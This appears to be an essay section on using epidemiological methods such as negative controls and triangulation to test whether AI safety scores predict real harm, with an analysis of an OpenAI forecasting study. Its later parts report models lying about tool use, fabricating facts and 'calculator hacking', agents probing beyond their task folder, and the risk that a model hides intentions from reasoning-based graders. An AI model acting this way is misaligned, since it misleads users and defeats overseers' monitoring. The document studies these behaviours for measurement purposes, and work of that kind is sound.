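Tempest-Walters concedes that the AI epidemiology proposal has a version of this problem. Experts who see a low alignment score may overrule the advice because of the score, so how often they overrule it isn't independent evidence that the score was right. The proposal therefore relies on later outcomes for validation, but overruling the advice affects those too.

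Sometimes the response to a prediction makes it come true. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical patient whose lungs fail after a stem-cell transplant. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital reserves its artificial-lung machines for patients with at least a 10% chance. The patient gets no machine and dies, which appears to confirm the prediction. When developers retrain the model on such cases, it predicts even lower survival for the next patient.

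A public safety score for an AI assistant could change the outcome it is meant to predict. If a bad score drives away careful customers and attracts fraudsters, the assistant's incident rate will rise even if the score was a random number.

### Freezing and hiding scores

The simplest protection against reverse causation is to record a score with its date, leave it unchanged, and count only later incidents. This would have shown that the company grades had no predictive value. However, people can still act on a frozen score, so the other three mechanisms remain. Researchers also need to compare companies with similar histories, because last year's scandal may have both lowered a company's grade and made journalists watch the company this year. Developers also update their assistants, so a score frozen for two years may describe a system that no longer exists.

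Researchers can stop people from reacting to a score by hiding it. When the hospitals in Wong and colleagues' study switched to the new sepsis score, their computers kept calculating the old one without alerting anyone. But doctors could still react to the new score, which probably flagged many of the same patients. Hiding a score also doesn't remove safeguards that people adopt for other reasons.

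Withholding a warning that probably works is also hard to justify, so hiding scores is easiest to defend while nobody knows whether they predict harm. Researchers can't hide benchmark results that are already published, but they could run a new, unpublished benchmark on assistants already in use.

A company could learn much the same thing without leaving dangerous outputs unchecked. Reviewers could examine a random sample of outputs without seeing the scores and record each failure before correcting it. In a sample of 1,000 outputs from the earlier example, they would find about 18 failures among 100 flagged outputs and 24 among 900 unflagged ones. The failure rate is again nearly seven times as high among flagged outputs. This method counts mistakes that would have cost customers money, so it depends on the reviewers' judgment of what would have happened.

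### Recording the safeguards

If a company records which outputs it reviewed, researchers may be able to estimate what would have happened without review. Suppose a staff shortage leaves a random fifth of the 1,000 flagged outputs unreviewed, and 40 of those 200 fail. Each output had a one-in-five chance of going unreviewed, so researchers count each unreviewed one five times (1/0.2). The 200 outputs then represent all 1,000, with 200 failures, for an estimated failure rate of 20% without review. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting.

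The method can't work if reviewers check every flagged output, because there is then no data on what happens without review. If reviewers skip outputs that look harmless, the method gives the wrong answer unless the records include what made those outputs look harmless.

Safeguards for a whole assistant are more complicated because they change over time. A company may add account monitoring after a bad month and relax it after a few good ones. Each month's incidents influence the next safeguard and partly result from the last one. Leaving the monthly incidents out of a regression confounds the comparison, but controlling for them removes some of the benefit of earlier monitoring from the estimate. *A First Course in Causal Inference* covers methods for such time-varying treatments, including weights that researchers calculate for each period. For AI, these methods would require dated records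 of every safeguard and the reasons for adopting it.

### Hormone therapy and heart disease

Some of the worst errors come from a study's design, and target trial emulation is a way to avoid them. Researchers first write the protocol of the randomized trial they would ideally run, then copy each part as closely as they can with existing records. The best-known example is hormone therapy.

Doctors prescribed hormones for the symptoms of menopause, and many observational studies suggested that the hormones also protected the heart. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* (Suissa, 2012) cites a 1998 summary of these studies, in which women taking oestrogen with progestin had 0.66 times the risk of coronary heart disease of women who took no hormones (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.84). The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned more than 16,000 women to this combination or a placebo.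 In 2002, it reported 1.29 times as much heart disease in the hormone group (1.02 to 1.63).

One of the observational studies, the Nurses' Health Study, compared women who were already taking hormones with women who were not. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, explain that women harmed by the hormones early on were less likely to be in the comparison, which left the users who had tolerated the treatment.

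A study can miss the harm an AI risk metric predicts if it starts after the harmful systems have been withdrawn. Suppose companies release ten assistants with poor scores and ten with good scores. In the first six months, four poor scorers and one good scorer cause serious incidents, and their companies withdraw them. A study that starts a year later with only the assistants still on sale will miss all five incidents and may find no difference between the two groups.

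*Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments* (Hernán, Alonso and colleagues, 2008) reanalysed the nurses' data as a sequence of trials. Each trial compared eligible women who had just started hormones with eligible women who had not.

| Group or period | Rate of heart disease in starters relative to non-starters | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First two years | 1.42 | 0.92 to 2.20 |
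| Entire follow-up | 0.96 | 0.78 to 1.18 |
| Women within 10 years of menopause | 0.84 | 0.61 to 1.14 |
| Other women | 1.12 | 0.84 to 1.48 |

Hansford and colleagues say the reanalysis found an increased risk similar to the trial's, which is too strong because every interval includes 1. The reanalysis removed most of the apparent protection but didn't show by itself that hormones cause heart disease. Hernán and colleagues concluded that differences in time since menopause and in length of follow-up could largely explain the disagreement with the trial.

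Suissa blames a different timing error, immortal time, for the apparent benefits of hormones in several other studies. It is easiest to see in Suissa's example of inhaled steroids for lung disease. A Canadian study counted patients as users if they collected a prescription within 90 days of leaving hospital. Anyone who died before collecting one counted as a non-user, so the users' group had a period in which nobody could die. With rounded numbers and an assumed average wait of 45 days, the calculation is:

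- As the study counted it, users had 1,000 deaths in 9,000 person-years and non-users had 1,400 in 9,000, a rate ratio of 0.71.
- After moving the 1,500 person-years before the first prescription to the non-users, the rates are 1,000/7,500 and 1,400/10,500, a ratio of 1.00.

The apparent 29% reduction in deaths disappears. An AI study would make this mistake if it counted an assistant that passed a safety audit ten months after release as "audited" from the start. If a company withdrew its assistant after a disaster in month three, that assistant would count as unaudited, so audits would seem to prevent disasters.

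The remedy is to check eligibility, assign the groups and start counting outcomes at the same moment, which epidemiologists call time zero. Hansford and colleagues cite a review of 200 observational drug studies, which found that more than 75% had at least one avoidable bias because they did not do this correctly.

Correct timing doesn't make the groups alike, however. In *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, Vart (2026) prefers "approximation" because observational data can't reproduce random assignment or blinding. Vart cites a comparison in which 28% of emulations differed from the real trials in statistical significance, even though researchers had chosen trials that seemed feasible to emulate. For the half of the trials that they couldn't copy closely, the figure was 50%, which Vart compares to flipping a coin. That comparison is a little harsh, since the correlation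 between the results was still 0.53, but the disagreement is a good reason not to treat an emulation as a trial.

### A target trial for a risk score

The most promising trial of a risk score would compare two versions of the same assistant that are on sale at the same time. The units would be the companies that use the assistant to answer customers.

| Part of the protocol | Ideal trial | Emulation from records |
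|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Companies about to use the assistant for the first time, with both versions available to them | Companies whose contracts show the same |
| Time zero | The day of random assignment, when the company starts using its version | The day the company starts using the version it chose |
| Comparison | The version with the safer score against the other, using a benchmark result recorded before time zero | The same, adjusted for type of customer, company size and existing safeguards |
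| Outcome | Customers' injuries and financial losses above a set amount, per million conversations | Complaints and insurance claims, judged by people who don't know the version |
| Follow-up | Twelve months for every company, even if it switches versions, plus a year for late reports | The same |

The protocol has to specify the exact version of each treatment, because a broad label can cover treatments with different effects. *Contemporary menopausal hormone therapy and risk of cardiovascular disease*, an emulated trial using Swedish records, found no significant change in risk with several common hormone treatments, but 1.52 times the rate of cardiovascular disease with another, tibolone.

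If researchers keep every company in its original group, they can estimate the effect of choosing a version, including the effects of any safeguards companies add later. They might also want to compare adding account monitoring within three months with never adding it, but nobody can tell on the first day which companies will do which. For such cases, Hansford and colleagues describe a method in which researchers copy each company's record into both groups, stop following a copy once the company departs from that group's plan, and use weights to correct for the dropped copies.

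If the two versions caused one and two serious incidents per million conversations, a single trial of this kind would need about 45 million conversations to collect the 68 incidents required to detect the difference. To test the score itself and not just one pair of versions, researchers would have to repeat the trial for many releases by different developers and see whether larger differences in score went with larger differences in harm. Even then, the results would apply only to versions that developers had been willing to sell.

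The emulation is weakest at adjusting for how companies choose a version. If a company picked one because it refuses less often, the contract probably won't show that.

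## Negative controls and triangulation

Researchers can adjust only for the confounders they have measured. In the trial emulated from company records, for example, nobody recorded why each company chose its version of the assistant. A negative control can reveal such confounding. Researchers repeat their analysis with an exposure or outcome for which the true effect should be zero. If they find an effect anyway, bias or chance must have produced it, and the same bias may have distorted the main result.

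Laboratory scientists routinely do something similar when they rerun an experiment without its key ingredient. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and two colleagues popularized the term in epidemiology in 2010. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, summarise their definition, which has two forms:

- A negative control outcome replaces the real outcome. The exposure must not cause it, and whatever confounds the exposure and the real outcome must also confound the exposure and the control.
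- A negative control exposure replaces the real exposure. It must not cause the outcome, and it must share the real exposure's confounders.

Hill already relied on this reasoning in his specificity viewpoint when he noted that the Welsh nickel workers died of other causes at normal rates. A negative control turns it into a test that researchers plan in advance.

### Flu vaccine before the flu season

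Many observational studies had reported that older people vaccinated against flu were much less likely to die during the flu season. But healthier people might have been more likely to get vaccinated. *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (Jackson et al., 2006) checked for this bias by comparing risks at different times of year. The vaccine should protect people only while flu is circulating, so any apparent benefit at other times suggests bias. The study followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over during an eight-year period. The table gives the risk for vaccinated people divided by the risk for unvaccinated people, with 95% confidence intervals.

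| Period | Death from any cause | Hospital admission for pneumonia or flu |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flu season | 0.39 (0.33 to 0.47) | 0.72 (0.59 to 0.89) |
| During the flu season | 0.56 (0.52 to 0.61) | 0.82 (0.75 to 0.89) |
| After the flu season | 0.74 (0.67 to 0.80) | 0.95 (0.85 to 1.07) |

Vaccinated people had a 61% lower risk of death before flu season began, when there was almost no flu for the vaccine to prevent. Jackson and colleagues concluded that relatively healthy people were more likely to get vaccinated, and that this bias was large enough to explain the entire apparent benefit during the season. Adjusting for the illnesses in people's medical records made the vaccine look even more protective before, during and after the season, so whatever made the two groups different was not captured in the records.

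*Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in the Elderly Based on Administrative Databases* found the same pattern among about 140,000 older people in the Canadian province of Manitoba. People who had been vaccinated every year and then skipped it had an especially high risk of death, even before flu season (odds ratio 2.45). A likely reason is that people who become seriously ill stop getting vaccinated.

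Some researchers objected to using the off-season as a control. The systematic review *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias* reports three of their arguments: some flu circulates in the months around the season, its effect on death rates can last for months, and frail people often get vaccinated. The first two could explain a small benefit outside the season, but not why the benefit was larger before the season than during it.

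The control is better for detecting the bias than for measuring it. Dividing the ratio during the season by the ratio before it gives 0.56/0.39 = 1.44, which would mean that the vaccine increased deaths by 44%. The bias was probably fading instead, because some people who were healthy when vaccinated fell ill over the following months. If the bias during the season was midway between the biases before and after it (on a logarithmic scale), it was about 0.54, and 0.56/0.54 is 1.04. The same calculation for hospital admissions gives 0.99. Neither figure suggests a benefit, but most deaths among older people are unrelated to flu, so a useful vaccine might have only a small effect on the total.

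### Controls for a risk score

Researchers could apply the same timing check to companies that choose between two versions of an assistant. Neither version can have hurt a company's customers before the company started using it. If the companies that chose the version with the safer score had fewer customers reporting financial losses even before the switch, they were probably already more careful or had less vulnerable customers.

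Complaints about billing or outages could serve as the control outcome in a comparison of assistants from different developers. An assistant's readiness to comply with harmful requests shouldn't affect whether its developer charges a customer twice. But an assistant with more users will have more billing complaints and more harmful incidents, and journalists are more likely to report either if the developer is famous. If assistants with safer scores also have fewer billing complaints, their refusals of harmful requests are unlikely to be the reason.

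The harm outcome and its negative control have to come from the same kind of source. Press attention affects how many harmful incidents reach a public database, but not how many customers write to a developer's help desk about their bills. Help-desk complaints would therefore be a poor control for incidents reported in the press, and billing disputes that reached the press would be a better one.

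An exposure control keeps the harmful incidents as the outcome but replaces the risk score with one that shouldn't affect them. For example, researchers could replace a refusal score with a crossword benchmark, since skill at crosswords doesn't prevent fraud. Capable models from rich developers probably do well at crosswords, so the benchmark shares two important confounders with the refusal score, capability and developer wealth. If a difference of one standard deviation in crossword scores predicted fraud as well as the same difference in refusal scores, capability or wealth could explain both associations. But a noisy crossword benchmark would make the confounding look smaller than it is. Bots and colleagues cite a simulation in which measurement error made corrections based on exposure controls unreliable.

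The score of a developer's next model could also be an exposure control, because a model can't cause incidents that happened before anyone built it. Successive models from one developer tend to refuse similar requests, so researchers would have to include the current and next models' scores in the same regression. They would also have to check for reverse causation, in which the incidents affect the next model's score.

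### The billing complaints

Suppose assistants with safer scores have half as many harmful incidents per conversation as the others, a rate ratio of 0.50. They also have fewer billing complaints, with a rate ratio of 0.55. If confounding multiplies the true rate ratio by some factor, then

observed rate ratio = true rate ratio × confounding factor.

The true ratio for billing complaints is 1, so the confounding factor is 0.55. If the same factor applies to harmful incidents, their true ratio is 0.50/0.55, or about 0.91, which is a reduction of about 9% rather than the apparent 50%.

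The corrected estimate is also less certain. If the two groups have equal use, with 40 and 80 harmful incidents and 550 and 1,000 billing complaints respectively, the 95% confidence interval is 0.34 to 0.73 for the original ratio and 0.61 to 1.35 for the corrected ratio. After the correction, the data are compatible with both a substantial benefit and some harm.

The correction assumes that confounding affects both outcomes equally. The next table shows the results if it does not. Confounding that is half as strong has a factor of √0.55, or about 0.74.

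| Confounding of harmful incidents, compared with billing complaints | Corrected rate ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Half as strong | 0.67 |
| Equally strong | 0.91 |
| One and a half times as strong | 1.23 |

Researchers can partly check the assumption with the confounders they have measured. If assistants from large developers have 0.6 times as many harmful incidents as those from small developers, and also 0.6 times as many billing complaints, the ratios match, as the assumption requires. If the ratios are instead 0.4 for incidents and 0.9 for complaints, developer size affects billing complaints much less than harmful incidents, and the correction will be too small. Outage complaints would provide a second check. But researchers use a negative control to correct for unmeasured confounders, and no check can show that these behave like the measured ones.

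Many researchers don't discuss the assumption that a negative control shares the biases of the variable it replaces. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls. Only 4.3% of the papers explained why the assumption should hold, and 43.5% did not specify which type of bias the control was meant to detect.

### How a control can mislead

A careful company may train its assistant to refuse harmful requests and also run a better billing department:

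score ← company's care → billing complaints

If care reduces harm only by making the assistant refuse more, the comparison of harmful incidents is unconfounded and the whole 50% reduction is real. Billing complaints would still have a rate ratio of 0.55, because careful companies make fewer billing mistakes, so dividing by 0.55 would wrongly remove almost all of the benefit. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) warn more generally in *Negative controls* that a biased control does not necessarily mean a biased main result.

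Billing complaints can have a rate ratio of 1 even when the comparison is confounded. Account monitoring, for example, prevents fraud but doesn't affect billing. If monitoring explained the whole difference in harmful incidents, the ratio could still be 1, and researchers might wrongly credit the refusals. Two biases could also cancel out to give a ratio of 1. Fame might double the share of billing complaints that reach the press while a good billing department halves the number of mistakes.

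A control can also violate the first condition, that the exposure must not affect it. Paying users may cancel and argue about a refund if an assistant keeps refusing harmless requests. Refusals would then increase billing complaints, and this effect could hide confounding in the opposite direction. Outages would be a safer control.

A negative control may show no association because it has too few events. With 20 billing complaints split evenly between two groups with equal usage, the 95% confidence interval for the rate ratio runs from 0.42 to 2.40, so the true ratio could still be 0.55. Researchers need to decide before the analysis what counts as a null result.

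Negative controls are also poor at detecting errors that push associations towards zero, such as recording incidents against the wrong assistant. To detect these errors, Bots and colleagues suggest positive controls, which are effects already known to be real. One example is the flattery in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. If a complaint record shows no increase in reports of flattery while that update was in use, it probably can't detect subtler differences between assistants either.

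### Using many controls

Drug-safety researchers often use dozens of controls at once. Bots and colleagues report using 37 in one example and 67 in another. OHDSI's *Method Validity*, from a handbook for researchers who study health records, describes testing whether a study design gives correct results on questions with known answers. Martijn Schuemie and colleagues also used controls to adjust the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect.

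The method treats the error in each control's estimate as a sample of the errors the study tends to make. Researchers fit a normal distribution to the logarithms of the controls' rate ratios, allowing for chance, and then compare the main result with that distribution instead of with zero:

z = (log of the main rate ratio − average error) / √(spread of errors² + standard error²).

Suppose 30 kinds of complaint unrelated to refusals have an average rate ratio of 0.8, with a spread of 0.3 on the logarithmic scale. The rate ratio of 0.50 from the billing example has a standard error of 0.19, which gives a z of −3.6 and a p-value of 0.0003 before calibration. Calibration changes z to −1.3 and the p-value to 0.19, so the result is no longer statistically significant.

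The controls used for calibration must together represent the biases of the main comparison, though each control doesn't have to share all of them. If account monitoring biased the main comparison but none of the 30 kinds of complaint used as controls, calibration would make the study look more accurate than it is. Calibration also makes real effects harder to detect, which is a serious problem when there are few incidents. Thirty kinds of complaint about the same 12 assistants would still provide evidence about only 12 assistants.

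### What triangulation requires

Every method so far depends on assumptions that nobody can fully check. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, recommend triangulation, which means answering the same causal question with several methods whose main biases differ and are unrelated. The aim is to estimate the unbiased effect, which is hard to measure directly.

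Researchers should state the main biases of each method and, where they can, which way each one pushes the result. Ideally, some of the biases run in opposite directions. If one method tends to exaggerate a benefit and another tends to hide it, but both find a similar benefit, bias is unlikely to explain the finding.

Lawlor and colleagues use the example of whether breastfeeding makes children slimmer. Studies that followed children over time found that breastfed children had a lower body-mass index (BMI). But in Britain, richer and better-educated mothers breastfeed more, and their children might be slimmer anyway. The association appeared in the British data but not in data from five low- and middle-income countries, where breastfeeding was either largely unrelated to wealth or more common among poorer mothers.

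A trial in Belarus randomly assigned 17,046 mothers to a breastfeeding programme or to usual care. The programme led to large differences in breastfeeding but had no effect on the children's BMI at age six and a half or eleven and a half. It might also have encouraged other healthy habits, but those would have made the children slimmer, so they can't explain why the trial found no effect.

Lawlor and colleagues added two negative controls, whether pigeons had invaded the family's home and whether mice had. Breastfed children were less likely to be obese at seven. Their homes were also less likely to have had pigeons, by about the same proportion, and more likely to have had mice. Breastfeeding has no effect on pigeons or mice, so confounding was the likely explanation for all three associations. A comparison of siblings was too small to help, but the other methods all suggested that breastfeeding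 had no meaningful effect on obesity.

### Four designs for one score

*A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* recommends choosing methods in advance so that they complement one another. A plan to test whether assistants that refuse more harmful requests cause less fraud might look like this.

| Design | Comparison | Most likely bias | Effect on the apparent benefit |
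|---|---|---|---|
| Across developers | Insurance claims per million conversations for assistants with safer and less safe scores | Careful developers also monitor accounts | Exaggerates it |
| Version changes | One assistant before and after a release that made it refuse more | The new version can do more, such as move money, so successful frauds are easier | Hides it |
| Staged rollout | Regions that have the new version and regions still waiting for it | Fraudsters move to the old version | Exaggerates it |
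| Case-control study | Assistants involved in frauds reported in the press and assistants used in similar conversations without fraud | Journalists follow famous developers, whose assistants have safer scores | Hides it |

These directions are assumptions about a particular market, and researchers would have to defend each one. For instance, if a new version also came with better filters, the second design might exaggerate the benefit instead. Researchers could avoid this by studying only releases that didn't change the filters.

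A staged rollout is a natural experiment, in which events outside the researchers' control expose some groups and not others. Suppose fraud in the first region falls from 10 to 6 cases per million conversations after the new version arrives, while fraud in a region still waiting for it falls from 8 to 7. The first rate fell by 4 and the second by 1, so the estimated effect is 3 fewer cases per million. This method, difference-in-differences, removes any permanent difference between the regions. It assumes that without the new version both rates would have fallen by the same amount.

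Fraudsters who move to the waiting region break that assumption. Each fraud that moves counts twice, as a reduction in the first region and an increase in the waiting region, even though nobody prevented it. To detect this, researchers could check whether fraud rose more in waiting regions that are easy to reach from the first one, perhaps because they share its language.

Companies already stagger the release of AI tools. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) studied an AI writing tool that the petition website Change.org released to different countries at different times. Its main analysis covered 279,131 petitions from the 65 weeks before the release and the 11 weeks after it, with Australia as the comparison country. The tool changed how people wrote petitions but did not make the petitions more successful. A rollout study of fraud would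 probably need much longer than 11 weeks, because frauds are rarer than petitions and often go undetected for months.

*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* also suggests using changes to safety filters, new laws and differences between countries' regulations as natural experiments. It points out that AI companies control most of the data. A researcher can often find out when a filter changed, but not how many conversations took place in each region.

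A case-control study needs less data from the companies because it starts with the incidents. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) shows why such a study needs controls. It collected 185 reports of psychological harm. Most involved ChatGPT, and the median length of chatbot use was 12 months. Without a comparison group, neither finding shows what increased the risk. ChatGPT's share may reflect its popularity, and 12 months may be typical of people who were never harmed.

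Using two control groups would help reveal bias. In the fraud study, one group could be ordinary conversations and the other billing disputes reported in the same newspapers. The newspapers' interest in famous developers should affect the frauds and the billing disputes similarly, so using the disputes as controls should remove much of that bias. Cancer researchers do this when they compare patients with one cancer to both healthy people and patients with other cancers. Security researchers have already used a case-control study to test severity scores for software vulnerabilities.

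### Agreement and disagreement

Suppose the comparison across developers and the rollout find rate ratios of 0.45 and 0.50, and the version changes and the case-control study find 0.60 and 0.65. If the first two overstate the effect and the last two understate it, as assumed, and chance doesn't explain the results, the true ratio is probably between 0.50 and 0.60. A sceptic who argued that refusals do nothing would have to propose several unrelated errors, some in the opposite direction from the one expected.

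If the first two designs found ratios near 0.5 and the other two found ratios near 1, the result would be much less clear, because refusals might have a real benefit that the second pair hid, or no benefit at all. Data on account monitoring would help. If monitoring is the explanation, adjusting for it should move the developer comparison towards 1. If large enough studies found no benefit even with the designs that tend to exaggerate it, that would be good evidence that refusals do little to prevent fraud.

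Study designs can also give different results because they measure different effects. Lawlor and colleagues compare three kinds of evidence on blood pressure and heart disease. The estimated benefit of lower blood pressure was smallest in drug trials, larger in cohort studies and largest in genetic studies. The expected biases would have produced a different order. The estimates probably differ because people had lower blood pressure for an average of about 5 years in the trials, 13 years in the cohort studies and 55 years in the genetic studies.

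For AI, the effect might shrink with time instead. A rollout may measure the effect in the first few weeks, before fraudsters learn to reword their requests, whereas a comparison of developers may measure it after fraudsters have learned. Both estimates could be right, but their average would not describe either period. Lawlor and colleagues advise against simply pooling results from designs with different biases.

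Several studies of the AI Incident Database would share the same bias from press coverage, so together they would not be triangulation. Using regression, matching and weighting on one dataset is not triangulation either. If nobody measured account monitoring, none of the three methods will adjust for it, and their results will be confounded even if they agree.

Combining databases doesn't necessarily remove reporting bias either. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children: 1,143 from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Together they give a broader picture of the harms, but they include only incidents that became public. The study acknowledges this bias and avoids causal claims. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from AI providers for harms that people are unlikely to report. Surveys have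 their own errors, since people forget or conceal what happened to them, but they would include harms that no journalist heard about.

### Studies of AI so far

A limited search found no study that tested an AI risk score with negative controls or triangulation. A few studies use related methods to examine the effects of AI, but not to test a risk score.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) comes closest to triangulation, combining social media data, users' own accounts and a theory of relationships. The social media analysis compares what people posted in the year before and the year after they started using AI companions, and measures the change against three groups of other users. Comparing people with their earlier selves removes permanent differences between them. But someone might turn to an AI companion after a bereavement, which would also change what they post. All three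 comparisons share that bias, so their agreement would not rule it out. The users' accounts could help by describing what else was happening in their lives.

*Generative AI and Two-Tiered Online Mental Health Communities* (2026) studied how counsellors on a Chinese mental-health platform responded to a new AI agent. It compared their activity with that of counsellors on another platform and with their own in the same months of the previous year, and also looked for a sudden change when the agent launched. A national event in the launch year could distort the comparison with the previous year, but it should affect both platforms and so distort the comparison between them less. But if the platform with the agent changed its pay or rules on launch day, the effect of that change could be mistaken for an effect of the agent in all three analyses. The study measured counsellors' activity, not harm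 to patients.

Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, followed 200 AI agents through 18 data-analysis tasks each. They recorded "curiosity" (opening a file the task did not require) and "probing" (going beyond the task folder or trying something the system blocked). Agents that had been curious earlier in a task had 1.96 times the odds of probing later in it (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 3.55), after adjustment for the underlying model, the task and how many commands the agent had run. Jiang and Colditz accept that an unmeasured confounder, such as a general tendency to explore, could explain this association.

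An exposure control could test for that. Curiosity in the next task can't cause probing in the current one, so if later curiosity predicted probing as well as earlier curiosity did, a lasting tendency would be the better explanation. The test would be imperfect because the agents kept notes between tasks, so probing might make them more curious later.

Jiang and Colditz's data also allow a rough second approach. Curiosity fell from 32% in the first six tasks to 19% in the later twelve, while probing stayed between 17% and 19%. They estimate that, if the association is causal, preventing curiosity would prevent a quarter of probing. The fall in curiosity should then have reduced probing by only about a tenth, too little for the study to detect reliably. The later tasks may also have given agents more reasons to probe.

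## Scores that have been checked against outcomes

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of AI safety benchmarks with recorded injuries or losses. The closest test comes from OpenAI, whose researchers forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave and then measured how often they did. Researchers in two older fields have compared severity scores for software flaws with real attacks, and crash-test ratings with real injuries.

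### Replaying old conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which OpenAI published in July 2026, uses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models released between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
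2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Have another model, the grader, check each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Use the share of replies that the grader marks as the forecast of the new model's misbehaviour rate.
5. After the release, run the same grader on the new model's real replies.

Eleven of the 20 kinds concern harmful content, such as hate or encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search. All 20 are rare. For GPT-5.4, the actual rates ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies, and a high rate is dangerous.

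The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One came from hard-prompt tests, which use real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Companies often run such tests before a release, but OpenAI had them for only nine of the 20 kinds. The other forecast was that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

### Getting the direction right

The hard-prompt tests and the simulation each predicted whether the rates of nine kinds of misbehaviour would rise or fall in three new releases, which gave 27 predictions per method. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the hard-prompt tests got the direction right 7 times (54%) and the simulation 12 times (92%). In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the hard-prompt tests were right 9 times and the simulation 8 times.

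The hard-prompt test for extremism accounts for much of the gap. No model ever failed it, so it could not predict a rise or a fall for any release, and the researchers counted all three ties as errors. Without extremism, the hard-prompt tests are right on 7 out of 10 predictions and the simulation on 9 out of 10, a difference of only two. A test that every model passes is useless for forecasting, so the criticism is fair, but it applies to only one test.

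The numbers are also small. In five of the 13 large changes, the simulation was right and the hard-prompt test was wrong, and the reverse never happened. If the two methods were equally good, a five-to-nil split in either direction would occur about one time in 16. Some of the changes involve very few replies. For example, the extremism rate for GPT-5.1 was 2 per 100,000 in a sample of about 200,000 conversations, or roughly four replies.

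### Getting the rates right

The simulation also predicts the rates themselves. Across 60 pairs of predicted and real rates (20 kinds of misbehaviour for each of three releases), the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, any forecast that reflects which kinds of misbehaviour are common will have a high correlation, because some are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4, for example, stated things it had reason to think false about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content.

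The simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 have a correlation of 0.88 with the published rates, but simply reusing GPT-5.2's rates gives 0.87. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes from GPT-5.2 is more informative. It is about 0.4 across all 20 kinds, and about 0.7 without one very bad forecast. Both figures are slightly inflated, because errors in GPT-5.2's measured rates shift the predicted and actual changes in the same direction.

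Before they saw the results for GPT-5.4, the researchers had chosen a formal way to compare forecasts. If the grader marks K of N replies and the forecast rate is p, the penalty is

−(K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)) / N.

The penalty is smallest on average when p is the true rate. The simulation had a lower penalty than the no-change forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average penalty was slightly higher (p-value 0.66). The study therefore provides no evidence that simulation predicts better overall than assuming no change.

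Common kinds of misbehaviour dominate the average, and three of them largely decided the result. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies.

| Kind of misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The first forecast succeeded in predicting a threefold rise, which nobody could have inferred from the old rate. The second got the direction of change wrong. The third, for calculator hacking, was the worst. In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this behavior would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

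The researchers traced this error by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. A faithful simulation should have reproduced the real rates, but it did not for the kinds with the largest errors. The error therefore came mainly from the simulated environment, including its imitation of the model's tools, rather than from a change in what users asked. The researchers estimate that a perfect environment would have reduced the largest error to about 2.5-fold, and they have since replaced the part they suspect. This is encouraging, but the improvement still has to be demonstrated on a new release.

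They also point out that the simulation did better where rates changed. It was closer than the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only 3 of the other 9. This defence is weaker than it seems, because a no-change forecast is bound to do well when little changes, and a developer doesn't know before the release which rates will change.

The simulation predicted real rates slightly better than the hard-prompt tests did, with a lower penalty for 6 of the 9 kinds of misbehaviour (p = 0.047). To turn a hard-prompt result into a predicted rate, the researchers fitted a line for each kind of misbehaviour to the results of three earlier models. Three points are very few, and some of the forecasts were far off. The line for help with non-violent crimes predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4.

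The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before they looked at the results. They then found and corrected an error that had put the hard-prompt forecasts at a disadvantage. The p-value was 0.13 for the first forecasts, 0.006 for the second and 0.047 after the correction. The researchers therefore say that the final result isn't confirmatory. Registering the second forecasts before seeing the results guards against wishful analysis, but only the first forecasts show what OpenAI could have known when it decided to release the model.

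### Misbehaviour in place of harm

The outcome in this study is a grader's opinion of the assistant's reply. The study didn't track anything that happened after the reply, including whether any user came to harm. For example, the real rate of sexual content rose from 89 to 110 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but the data can't show whether the extra replies hurt anybody.

The forecast and the outcome also come from the same graders. If a grader misses half of a model's lies both in the simulation and in real use, the forecast will look accurate even though both measured rates are half the true rates. For several kinds of dishonesty, the graders rely on the model's written reasoning, so a model that learned to hide its intentions in that reasoning would look honest both before and after release.

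The study covers only users who let OpenAI train on their conversations, and it excludes temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and software that connects to the models directly. Fraudsters have good reason to prefer temporary chats, so misuse is probably less common in the sample than in ChatGPT as a whole. A sample of one million conversations will also usually miss a disaster that happens once in ten million conversations.

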